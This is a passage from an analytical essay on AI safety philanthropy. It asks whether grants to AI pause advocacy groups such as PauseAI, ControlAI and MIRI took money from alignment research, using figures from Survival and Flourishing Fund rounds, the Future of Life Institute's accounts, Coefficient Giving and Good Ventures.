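The third row overstates advocacy, because some of FLI's staff do research or make grants. The first row may already include some of FLI's lobbying. If the starting total is $400 million and lobbying stays at $20 million, the share in the last row rises to 14%.

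Public First Action, in the last row, is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three political action committees. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had given it $20 million, on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The group had sent the committees at least $5.5 million, which must have come from other donors, whose names it does not disclose. Its known income alone was larger than the best guess for all direct lobbying a year earlier, so an estimate from 2025 is already a poor guide to how much political money there is. Hashim and Irwin describe safety committees gaining further ground by October. That month, Leading the Future, a rival committee that launched with over $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations for the quarter.

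Much of this new money may not have come out of research budgets. Anthropic employs its own alignment researchers, and a company weighing a political donation against its other spending is not deciding whether to fund Redwood Research instead. Gifts from individuals are harder to judge. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave directly to the committees, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. People like them know the research groups well and might otherwise have funded one, but they might equally have kept the money.

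The former CAIP employee cites an estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, but thinks five to one is more realistic. Those ratios would make advocates between a sixth and a quarter of the governance workforce. This is compatible with advocacy getting 3% of the money, because the 3% is a share of funding that includes technical research, while the headcount covers only governance.

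Advocacy's share can also fall without advocacy losing any money. If total funding doubled from $800 million to $1.6 billion and lobbying stayed at $20 million, lobbying's share would halve from 2.5% to 1.25%.

### The most that research could have lost

If every dollar PauseAI received up to December 2025 would otherwise have gone to alignment research (n = 0 and r = 1 in the displacement formula), research would have lost at most about $840,000 over three years.

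PauseAI's entire income of $840,000 is about 0.1% of one year's AI safety funding if the total is $800 million, and about 0.2% if it is $400 million. Its biggest known gift, from FLI in 2025, was 0.06% or 0.12% of that year's total. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $840,000 would have paid for one researcher for about four years. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a single grant of $36 million. PauseAI's entire income would have added a little over 2% to that grant.

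With FLI's grant to PauseAI US included, the most alignment research could have lost is just over $1 million, plus whatever that group received before. The true loss is almost certainly smaller, since some donors would otherwise have given to another campaign or a different cause. Even the maximum is far too small to support a claim that PauseAI has seriously reduced the money available for alignment research.

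ControlAI could substantially raise pause advocacy's share of the money. In a year when PauseAI and PauseAI US together received $700,000, ControlAI would have needed more than $7 million for the three to reach 1% of an $800 million total. Its own proposal is for $50 million a year, which is about 6% of that total, or an eighth of a $400 million total. If that money came from donors who now pay for research, the loss to research would be serious. PauseAI's most ambitious budget, $3.5 million a year, would be less than 0.5% of the $800 million total.

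The same arithmetic better supports the claim that research deprives advocacy of money. Half of 1% of $800 million is $4 million, more than enough to fund PauseAI's largest scenario. A shift in the big funders' priorities too small for most researchers to notice could transform a campaign group, though it is unclear whether those funders would ever consider such a grant.

The ceiling covers only gifts diverted from research, not scientists who quit to campaign, grantmakers' time or any donors whom a campaign discourages from giving to the field at all. The trade-off may also be larger for a single funder than for the field. The 2025 gift to PauseAI, for example, was equal to nearly 2% of FLI's grants to other charities that year.

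All these percentages could soon be out of date. Stan projects that the next wave of safety funding will reach $40 billion a year, depending on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. That is fifty times the $800 million guess for 2025 and too speculative to budget on, but a much smaller increase would still change which resource is short. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich within months and to look for ways to improve policy, but argues that Washington has only a handful of advocacy groups able to use their money. He writes that these donors might overfund those few groups or hold off altogether. If a new campaign group raised money from donors who would otherwise hold off, it would take nothing from research.

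## Funders that pay for both: Tallinn, SFF and FLI

Tallinn and FLI fund both campaigns and research, so the two kinds of work compete directly for their money. SFF publishes a table of recipients and amounts after each funding round. FLI publishes its total spending but gives much less detail about who receives its grants.

### How the S-process divides the money

The S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gives the clearest account of the mechanics. A round takes six to eight months and runs roughly as follows:

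1. Groups apply through a single form.
2. Recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve that shows how much good they expect another dollar to do. The curve normally slopes down, because a group's first dollars pay for its most important work.
3. Software goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn, it allocates money to whichever applicant the recommender values most at that point.
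4. The recommenders look at the provisional results, vote on which applicants to discuss, and redraw their curves if someone changes their mind. The software then recalculates.
5. Tallinn draws curves for the recommenders themselves, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar. A recommender he trusts more controls more money.
6. Tallinn makes final adjustments. He can turn down a recommendation, or fund something the process did not endorse.

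Tallinn used that freedom in 2023, when he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The recommenders would have given it $223,000.

SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. A controversial campaign group therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender, not a majority. Recommenders can publicly disendorse grants they object to, but in the 2024 and 2025 tables they disendorsed only grants to a charter cities group, a fertility company and a small technology company, and no advocacy grants.

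Zvi Mowshowitz has taken part in SFF's process four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the process is imperfect but works well enough for people to state their values honestly. Recommenders could game it by distorting their curves, but he thinks other recommenders would notice.

### A contest for the last dollar

Suppose a recommender has $450,000 to divide among a research laboratory, a campaign group and a biosecurity project. She scores the first dollar at 10 for the laboratory, 6 for the campaign group and 5 for the biosecurity project. Each recipient's score falls by 1 for every $50,000 it receives.

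The laboratory gets the first $200,000, which lowers its score to 6, level with the campaign. The two then split $100,000 equally, which lowers both scores to 5, level with the biosecurity project. All three split the last $150,000 equally. The laboratory ends up with $300,000, the campaign with $100,000 and the biosecurity project with $50,000, and another dollar to any of them would score 4.

If the campaign had not applied, the laboratory would have received $350,000 and the biosecurity project $100,000. The campaign's $100,000 cost the laboratory only $50,000, even though the laboratory was by far the recommender's favourite. In the displacement formula, r is therefore 0.5.

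Tallinn's choice of recommenders can also matter less than it appears to. Suppose he takes $50,000 of the $450,000 away from this recommender and gives it to a colleague who cares only about the campaign. If the curves apply to a group's total funding, the first recommender sees that the campaign already has $50,000 and gives it only $50,000 more, so the totals don't change. But if the colleague gets $150,000 and spends it all on the campaign, the campaign receives more than the first recommender would ever have given it. She then has $300,000 to divide between the other two groups, and the laboratory's total falls to $275,000. A recommender's enthusiasm for a campaign reduces research funding only when it pushes the campaign's funding beyond what the other recommenders wanted for it.

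### Early grants, matching pledges and tracks

Some of the money goes out before anyone has made this comparison. Speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects, can approve a speculation grant that usually arrives within a month. If the recommenders later settle on a larger amount, SFF pays the difference, and if they settle on less, the group keeps the full speculation grant. In 2025, this helped both a research organisation and an advocacy group. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had already received about $434,000 when the recommenders settled on $289,000. The Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation, had received $520,000, and the recommenders settled on $383,000.

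SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Since 2024, a group has generally needed a speculation grant to be evaluated, so this figure isn't an approval rate and doesn't show how many applicants the speculators turned away.

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. Under a pledge, Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere, at a rate the group chooses, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. The software favours groups that accept pledges, since it counts the outside money as part of the benefit. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) describes the scheme as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

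Matching pledges extend the competition to other donors' money. FAR AI, a research organisation, chose the lowest matching rate, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. MIRI chose a one-to-one rate and had to raise $1.39 million. If the outside donors would otherwise have given to another AI group, a pledge to a campaign could take money from research, or the reverse, even though Tallinn's budget was unaffected.

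The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with three recommenders, alongside its Main Track since 2024. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that a panel seeking bipartisan consensus might neglect values that one political side champions. The Freedom Track focuses on AI that concentrates authority, and the Fairness Track on AI that benefits only a privileged few. Applicants can flag their interest in a track, but every eligible application goes to all three panels.

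A track's name identifies who chose a grant but gives little indication of what the grant was for. In 2025, the Freedom Track's recommenders allocated $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Applications flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million from all the tracks combined.

### Where the 2025 money went

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million for 89 organisations. About $29.4 million of this, or 86%, was for AI. Because some recipients also work on other causes, the AI total could be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to other subjects, including forecasting and longevity.

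The table below sorts the AI grants of $500,000 or more by the recipient's main work. Nearly all SFF grants are for general support, so each grant is counted in full under one category. Groups that do a substantial amount of more than one kind of work, or that serve the whole field, count as mixed. The table leaves out Medronho, which received $564,000, because SFF's announcement doesn't describe Medronho's work.

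| Category | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | PIBBSS, FAR AI, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program, METR | $3.8 million | 20% |
| Governance research | RAND's technology and security centre, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $3.6 million | 20% |
| Advocacy | AI Policy Institute, CAIS Action Fund, CivAI, Encode | $3.5 million | 19% |
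| Mixed | AI Futures Project, MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure, Palisade Research, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Foundation for American Innovation | $7.6 million | 41% |

These 20 grants account for about 63% of the AI money. The three clear categories are almost equal, so neither research nor advocacy dominates Tallinn's larger grants.

The mixed category is twice the size of any other, and it contains the largest single grant, $2.04 million to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how AI might develop. Its forecasts are research, but the group also wants the public and officials to act on them. Counting the AI Futures Project and MIRI as advocacy would double that category's share from 19% to 39%. Counting them as governance research instead would bring that category's share to 39%. Any estimate of how much SFF spends on advocacy therefore depends on how these two groups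 are classified.

### The grant that comes closest to pause advocacy

Of the four pause campaigners, only MIRI appears in the 2025 table. The other three, PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI, are not in the 2024 table either. MIRI's grant grew from $54,000 in 2024 (0.3% of the round) to $1.61 million in 2025 (almost 5%). Only part of that money was for pause advocacy, because MIRI also does governance research.

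Two MIRI employees were Main Track recommenders in 2025, but the Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000. The other $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track, whose recommenders were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and one anonymous person. The Freedom Track also gave $1 million to PIBBSS, which supports researchers who study intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, and $689,000 to ACS Research, an alignment group. The same three people therefore compared MIRI, a campaigning organisation, with research groups.

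The Freedom Track's other grants allow a rough estimate of how much money MIRI's funding displaced from technical AI research. The track gave $12.4 million to recipients other than MIRI, and about $3 million of that, or 24%, went to technical AI research. If MIRI's $1.56 million had been split the same way, technical AI research would have received about $370,000 more, or about 6% of what it received in the whole round.

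The true figure could be quite different. The recommenders had already given laboratories as much as they wanted to at that level of funding, so any further money might have gone elsewhere. Tallinn might also have spent less. All but $215,000 of MIRI's grant was a matching pledge, so the full sum depended on other donors. Even if every dollar would otherwise have gone to research, research would have lost $1.6 million from a $34.3 million round.

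### Did research fall as advocacy rose?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommendations, so the round grew by about 80% the following year. The next table uses the same sorting rule for both years, but counts grants of every size.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $2.7 million (14%) | $5.9 million (17%) |
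| Advocacy | $2.6 million (14%) | $4.9 million (14%) |
| MIRI, AI Futures Project and Palisade Research | $1.1 million (6%) | $4.8 million (14%) |
| Whole round | $19.0 million | $34.3 million |

The research row covers groups that mainly study how to align or test AI systems, and MATS, which trains people to do so. It excludes university work on fairness, pure mathematics and some small borderline cases. Advocacy includes lobbying, litigation and monitoring companies. Seven groups fell into this category in 2024, including the Center for AI Policy.

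Funding for research more than doubled, and its share rose slightly. Advocacy funding nearly doubled and kept its share. Funding grew fastest for the three groups in the third row, which study AI risk and also try to persuade people about it. Their combined total more than quadrupled.

The change in research's share depends on how CAIS is classified, since it does technical research but also works on public understanding of AI risk. SFF's recommended grant to CAIS fell from $1.15 million to $289,000. If CAIS were counted as research, research funding would still have grown, from $3.8 million to $6.2 million, but its share would have slipped from 20% to 18%. The CAIS Action Fund's grant also fell, from $1.62 million to $772,000, so SFF does not appear to have moved money from CAIS's research to its lobbying. Most of the rise in advocacy funding went to the AI Policy Institute, whose grant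 grew from $142,000 to $1.64 million.

The comparison is less favourable to research once matching pledges are taken into account. About $3 million of the $5.9 million for research in 2025 was conditional on outside donations, compared with only $50,000 of the money for advocacy. That left research groups with at most $2.9 million guaranteed, barely more than in 2024, while guaranteed money for advocacy rose from $2.6 million to $4.8 million. However, applicants chose whether to accept matching pledges, and were evaluated more favourably if they did. Without the pledges, the research groups might have received less money in total, but with fewer conditions.

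The Survival and Flourishing Fund also ran a separate round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce rules on how people use them. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $4.1 million for that round and no successor in 2025. This work is engineering rather than alignment research in the strict sense, because it aims to control the chips and not the AI system's behaviour. If we count it as technical research anyway, total technical funding fell from $6.8 million in 2024 to $5.9 million in 2025. The fall would come from the end of a one-off round that had its own call for applications and in which no advocacy group competed.

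Some research programmes lost SFF money. MATS received about $1.17 million in the second half of 2023 through two related grants, then $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center had grants in 2024 but are absent from the 2025 table. A group can drop out because it didn't apply, found another funder or impressed the recommenders less, so these cases don't show that advocacy displaced research. Grants to FAR AI and METR each more than doubled over the same period.

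### Earlier rounds and the 2026 round

The rounds before 2024 are harder to compare, since SFF sometimes ran two a year and included other programmes in its totals. Its announcements add up to $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021, $18.1 million in 2022, $42.3 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $34.9 million in 2025. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that went through Lightspeed Grants.

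Most of the pause money in Tallinn's tables for 2023 came through Lightspeed. Three grants to people or groups seeking a pause or moratorium totalled $138,900, or 0.7% of the $18.8 million that the two programmes recommended in the second half of that year. Campaigners were among many small applicants at the time, and the same tables list dozens of individuals who received grants for technical projects, many below $100,000. MIRI's 2025 grant was much larger, but it went to an established institute rather than a protest movement.

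For 2026, SFF budgeted a combined $14 million to $28 million for its three original tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness) and $6 million to $12 million for three new theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to announce the results of the original tracks in September and those of the theme rounds by the end of November.

If SFF keeps to that plan, AI groups will be competing for less than the $34.3 million of 2025, whatever happens to advocacy, so a fall in research grants in 2026 could be due to the new themes. It would be better to compare technical research with advocacy within the three original tracks, and to separate guaranteed money from pledges. But SFF's budgets are a weak guide to its spending. It estimated $5 million to $15 million for 2024 and distributed $19.9 million, and estimated $10 million to $20 million for 2025 and recommended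 $34.3 million.

These overruns suggest that Tallinn's budget is not fixed, which matters for displacement. If he spends more when recommenders find more they like, an appealing campaign might make the round larger, though he might then give less in later years.

Tallinn's reported grants grew from $22 million in 2021 (Tallinn, 2022, *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*) to $51 million in 2024. He had pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 Ether, a cryptocurrency, each year at that year's lowest price. This set a minimum of $14.4 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2024, and he exceeded it both times. The pledge has now ended. While it lasted, the price of Ether set the minimum, so a good application could affect only how much he gave above it.

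The $51 million is also about twice what SFF's two 2024 rounds distributed. Tallinn gives through other routes, including SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The tables above may therefore not reflect how he divides his total giving.

### What Tallinn says he wants to fund

Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, sets out the priorities that Tallinn gave to applicants and recommenders. Shapira is a recommender in the 2026 round. Reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction comes first, and Tallinn divides work on it into two kinds:

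- Restrictive efforts include certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, labels for AI-generated interaction, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off-switches.
- Constructive efforts accept that advanced AI may arrive anyway. They include tools that improve collective human intelligence, AI for health care, quantitative safety guidelines that people can read and check, controls in hardware, and moral ideas that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat humans well.

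A campaign for a pause fits the restrictive list quite well, because a limit on training runs is close to what PauseAI wants and an off-switch would let governments enforce it. Much ordinary alignment research, such as studying the inner workings of neural networks, is not named on either list. Someone who read only the priorities might expect campaigns to do better than laboratories at getting funded.

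The grants don't follow that pattern. Technical research received more than advocacy in 2025, and three of the four pause groups received nothing in the published table. This is partly because much of the work on restricting AI is itself research. Somebody has to work out how to certify a data centre before a legislator can require it, and several of the governance institutes study questions like this. The 2024 hardware round also funded technical work in support of restriction.

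Shapira's lists also distinguish between regulating AI and halting it. Liability laws and labels would allow development to continue, so a group could lobby for them without mentioning a pause. One critic complained to Tallinn that his restrictive priorities were too soft and put almost no pressure on AI companies. That criticism is fair for the labelling rules, but harder to apply to a global off-switch.

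Tallinn's investments are another reason for him to expect his budget to grow. Shapira describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If the shares bring him much more money to give away, recommenders' time could become scarce instead of money, and a grant to MIRI would affect PIBBSS less than it did in 2025.

### The applicants next in line

SFF's tables list the grant recipients but not the recommenders' curves, so they don't show who would have received an advocacy group's money if the group hadn't. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it. With every recommender's curves, an outsider could remove MIRI and rerun the calculation, as in the invented example above.

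The nearest public substitute is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), a list for other donors of recommended grants beyond the level that Tallinn chose to fund. For a small grant, the list should be a good guide to what was displaced, because a dollar not given to a campaign would probably go to the same place as an extra dollar. It is a less reliable guide for a grant as large as MIRI's in 2025, which could have changed several recommenders' priorities at once. Even a perfect list would not show whether Tallinn would otherwise have spent the money that year.

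### FLI's change of emphasis

FLI began as a funder of research. Soon after it was founded in 2014, Elon Musk provided seed money for what FLI calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, which made its research grants in 2015. FLI now refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's own company, SpaceXAI.

Vitalik Buterin's unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment, made FLI much less dependent on new donors. In 2024, individual and new donors contributed $85,000, about 0.5% of what FLI spent. Very little of the money for FLI's campaigns therefore comes from donations that research groups might otherwise attract. Most of it is money that FLI could otherwise give out as grants or keep in the endowment to use later.

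The accounts for 2024 and 2025 show spending on grants and on outreach rising together:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $8.3 million (49%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
| Media and outreach | $1.9 million (11%) | $5.8 million (13%) |
| Total spending | $17 million | $46.2 million |

Grants and outreach at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, with grants growing by about $18 million and outreach by about $4 million. There is no sign in these totals that FLI cut its grants to pay for publicity. The 2024 amounts are approximate because FLI published unaudited percentages of a rounded total, while the 2025 figures come from audited statements.

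FLI's public image has changed more than its budget. The Future of Life Institute's home page lists four recent projects, three of them labelled as communications: an assembly, a declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human. The fourth, its AI Safety Index, comes under policy and research. A visitor could easily take FLI for a campaign group, but grants to other organisations still made up more than half of its spending in 2025.

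FLI's accounts give no breakdown of the $26.7 million in grants, however, so it can't all be assumed to have funded research. Its gifts to PauseAI and PauseAI US count as advocacy under the rule used for SFF, but they are only a small part of its grantmaking. The clearest sample of its other choices comes from the second half of 2023, when FLI joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's round and gave $1.55 million to four groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future Society, the Oxford China Policy Lab and AI Impacts. All four count as governance research, and none of the money went to technical laboratories. These grants are too few and too old to show how FLI divided a much larger sum two years later.

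FLI's accounts do not list individual programmes, so they cannot show whether a particular research programme lost funding. The programme that Musk seeded had its own funding, so we would expect it to wind down as that money ran out, with or without a new interest in campaigning. If FLI had ended a programme early to free money for campaigns, that would be evidence of displacement. FLI's annual tax returns should help, since US charities have to name the larger domestic grants they make. Sorting the grants from several years of returns would show whether funding for technical research grew along with other grants or shrank while the total grew.

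FLI's own outreach could have displaced more research funding than anything it has given to PauseAI. If FLI had spent the $5.8 million on alignment research in 2025, laboratories would have received about seven times what PauseAI received from all donors in its first three years. But FLI might instead have left the money in its endowment. Research would then have gained nothing that year, though the directors could still have spent the money on either kind of work later.

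## Why the largest donors fund little pause advocacy

Coefficient Giving spends several times as much on AI safety as Tallinn and FLI combined, but there is little sign that it funds campaigns to pause AI. If it would never do so, most of the field's money was never available to the campaigners.

### What Coefficient Giving funds

Staff at Coefficient Giving investigate proposals and recommend grants to donors, usually Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations start. Adding roughly $160 million from smaller funders brings AI safety philanthropy in 2025 to about $510 million, although some commitments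 run for several years.

Technical research has taken a growing share of Coefficient Giving's AI funding. In the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says that its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Those amounts were 27% and 45% of its total AI funding in those years.

The 2026 grants are larger still. Coefficient is giving $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Grants for training are smaller. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists about $2.3 million for two research fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

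Coefficient also funds some advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes a grant of $3 million over two years to an AI advocacy group that does not ask for a pause. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes another grant of the same size, for promoting AI issues, policy research and education. Together, the grants come to $3 million a year, a little less than PauseAI's most ambitious budget and under 1% of what Coefficient committed to AI in 2025.

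Berger writes that Coefficient has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar in each of its funds does about the same amount of good. By that standard, a pause group would have to look better than the weakest grant Coefficient already makes. But he also wants staff to spend less time on such comparisons and more on creating organisations that don't exist yet. Its AI governance team made a similar shift in January 2026, closing its open call for proposals so that staff could look for gaps themselves, according to a copy of its notice on Granted AI, a grants listing site. A campaign group that nobody at Coefficient has thought of now has fewer ways to seek funding. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a call that takes applications continuously, but mainly for developing people and organisations,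 not for direct work.

The available evidence does not establish that Coefficient has never funded a pause group. Open Philanthropy kept a public database of grants but used its own principles to decide what to include. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking money, bases its Coefficient figures on public grants only. The former Center for AI Policy (CAIP) employee who estimated advocacy's share of funding found only one Coefficient grant to a 501(c)(4) group in the public lists, to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That search would have missed any grants to PauseAI or PauseAI US, because neither is a 501(c)(4).

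### Limited staff and comparative advantage

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Coefficient's AI governance and policy grantmaking, wrote that people can't tell from a refusal why Coefficient declined a project, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He said his team often thought a project was good but was busy with something else that quarter, or thought another funder suited it better. For example, a policy group outside the United States may be better off with local donors, and some groups prefer a funder without Coefficient's past or present connections to AI companies.

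A refusal is therefore not proof of hostility to PauseAI, nor can other donors take it as proof that expert staff examined the group and found it weak.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on its grantmaking, even though a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Its catastrophic risk teams made most of their grants above $20 million in 2026. A grantmaker who can move $70 million to Redwood Research has little reason to spend the same hours on PauseAI, which needs $300,000 a year to survive. But the staff shortage can't explain a refusal to fund ControlAI, whose proposal is for $50 million a year. Coefficient hasn't always avoided small grants either. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people.

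Muehlhauser gave another reason, which applies better to pause groups. His team was unsure how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so it had mostly funded training and basic knowledge rather than advocacy for specific interventions. A pause is a very specific intervention, and a funder that doubts whether it would help can still pay for researchers whose findings would be useful under several policies.

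He called AI companies' precautions inadequate and said that groups his team supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies opposed. Some critics still suspect that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes the funder reluctant to pressure the industry. The former CAIP employee doubted that profit was the motive and thought it more likely that some influential people trusted the companies to behave responsibly and saw lobbying as premature.

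Coefficient's history also suggests that it doesn't dislike activism in general. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics thought that zoning rules raised the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change them. Berger made early grants to groups that were, and Coefficient became the largest funder of the young pro-housing movement. PauseAI could argue that AI is in the same position now, but Coefficient's staff seem to have been more confident about what housing policy should be than about a pause.

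Coefficient's policy spending may grow without reaching the pause groups. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over its work on American AI policy from Muehlhauser. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific, technological and industrial progress. He says philanthropy should build capable institutions and make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf", which sounds more like funding think tanks than rallies.

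### What Good Ventures will not fund

Coefficient's staff recommend grants, but donors decide whether to fund them. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, became the most persistent critic of this change. He argued that Good Ventures had dropped some topics and had also blacklisted people and groups by association, refusing to fund even their good work on AI risk. He wrote that an organisation seeking money now had to avoid saying anything odd or controversial that might embarrass Moskovitz. He listed MIRI among the groups that could no longer get funding. Habryka had a stake in the matter, because Lightcone had lost its funding too. He warned that he was speculating about motives and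 was more likely than usual to have details wrong.

In his reply, Moskovitz agreed that he was making broad cuts, and said he could not know every grantee or escape responsibility, "reputationally or otherwise", for what they did. But he denied that public relations was the whole explanation. He said his attention, energy and political influence were more limited than his money, and he had chosen to leave areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. He hoped other donors would take them on.

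That exchange makes reputational caution a plausible reason for avoiding pause groups, but doesn't prove it was the reason. The argument was mostly about the moral status of digital minds, the rationalist community around Lightcone, and animal welfare. Moskovitz did not say he objected to PauseAI or to a pause. A campaign that stages protests and publicly attacks AI companies does seem likely to cause a donor trouble. Someone who believed in a pause might accept that trouble, but Moskovitz might also lack that conviction.

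The restrictions on conservative groups are better documented. Habryka claimed that Coefficient would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser said this claim was much too strong, but confirmed that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He added that his team had money available from other donors but could find few good projects. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* may be an example. It describes a final grant of $423,500 to a right-leaning think tank for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, but gives no reason for the exit.

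In October 2025, Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and reopened its funding for digital minds. Any current refusal to fund pause groups, whatever the reason, might also change.

Good Ventures' preferences also constrain Coefficient Giving less than they used to. In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than 95% of the giving that Coefficient influenced, but Muehlhauser disputed that estimate. Coefficient says other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total of just over $1 billion. Habryka would exclude any money those donors would have given without Coefficient's advice.

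### The fear that advocacy will backfire

A failed campaign can make later campaigns harder, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. The former CAIP employee found that few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but many demanded much stronger leadership from advocacy groups than from research groups.

One fear is that a clumsy group will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. CAIP tried to prevent this by building relationships with both parties. Its defenders also argue that AI is entering politics anyway, so the choice is between careful advocates and careless ones. That is a good argument for funding careful advocates, but a funder may still doubt that a particular group is careful.

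Another fear is that advocates will get a bad law passed that can't be repealed. On average, Congress fully repeals less than one law in each two-year term. A group can reduce this risk by writing an expiry date into its bill, though a weak law that expires may do little for safety.

Funders also worry that one group will use up attention that a better group needs. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. CAIP's supporters cite this estimate to show how badly Congress needs advocates, but it also strengthens the funders' worry, because a single half-hour meeting would use up the whole year's time. However, meetings might make people curious and so create more time for the next group. Representative Bill Foster attended other AI safety events after visiting one where CAIP showed politicians the risks of AI, but his example alone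 can't establish whether meetings generally have this effect.

All three concerns probably apply more strongly to pause groups, which make bigger demands and rely on volunteers whom a funder can't vet. Tallinn and FLI face the same concerns, as any donor would, but have accepted the risk in some cases.

### What tax law rules out

American tax law makes some advocacy expensive to fund. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, and many foundations, employer matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charity after taking the deduction) cannot or will not give to such groups. The former CAIP employee estimated that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them. A 501(c)(3) that gives too much to lobbying groups also risks its own tax status.

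A 501(c)(3) charity can do some lobbying. If it opts into the spending test, lobbying can make up 20% of the first $500,000 it spends in a year and a smaller share of anything above that. A charity with a $500,000 budget could spend $100,000 on lobbying and the rest on public education or training volunteers. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

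The law keeps many institutions from funding ControlAI's American arm, a 501(c)(4), but it doesn't keep them from funding PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3). It also didn't prevent Coefficient from supporting Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Several smaller funders do seem to exclude groups because of their tax status. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, leaves 501(c)(4) groups out of its AI recommendations, and the former CAIP employee found no grants to them from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks. Ordinary households may be these groups' natural supporters. Most households do not itemise deductions, so they lose little by giving to a lobbying group instead of a charity. Since 2026, the most they forgo is a deduction of $1,000 ($2,000 for a couple) for cash gifts to charities.

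### The Center for AI Policy as a test case

CAIP, a 501(c)(4), began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In a spring 2025 fundraising appeal, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the group would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. It closed later that year.

CAIP's main product was a model law, first published in April 2024. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to pay for independent safety audits, and a small government office could block a system's release if an audit was inadequate. The draft also covered legal liability for catastrophes and monitoring of large data centres. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors, to appeal to Republicans. CAIP did not advocate a pause, although it wanted the government to be able to impose one.

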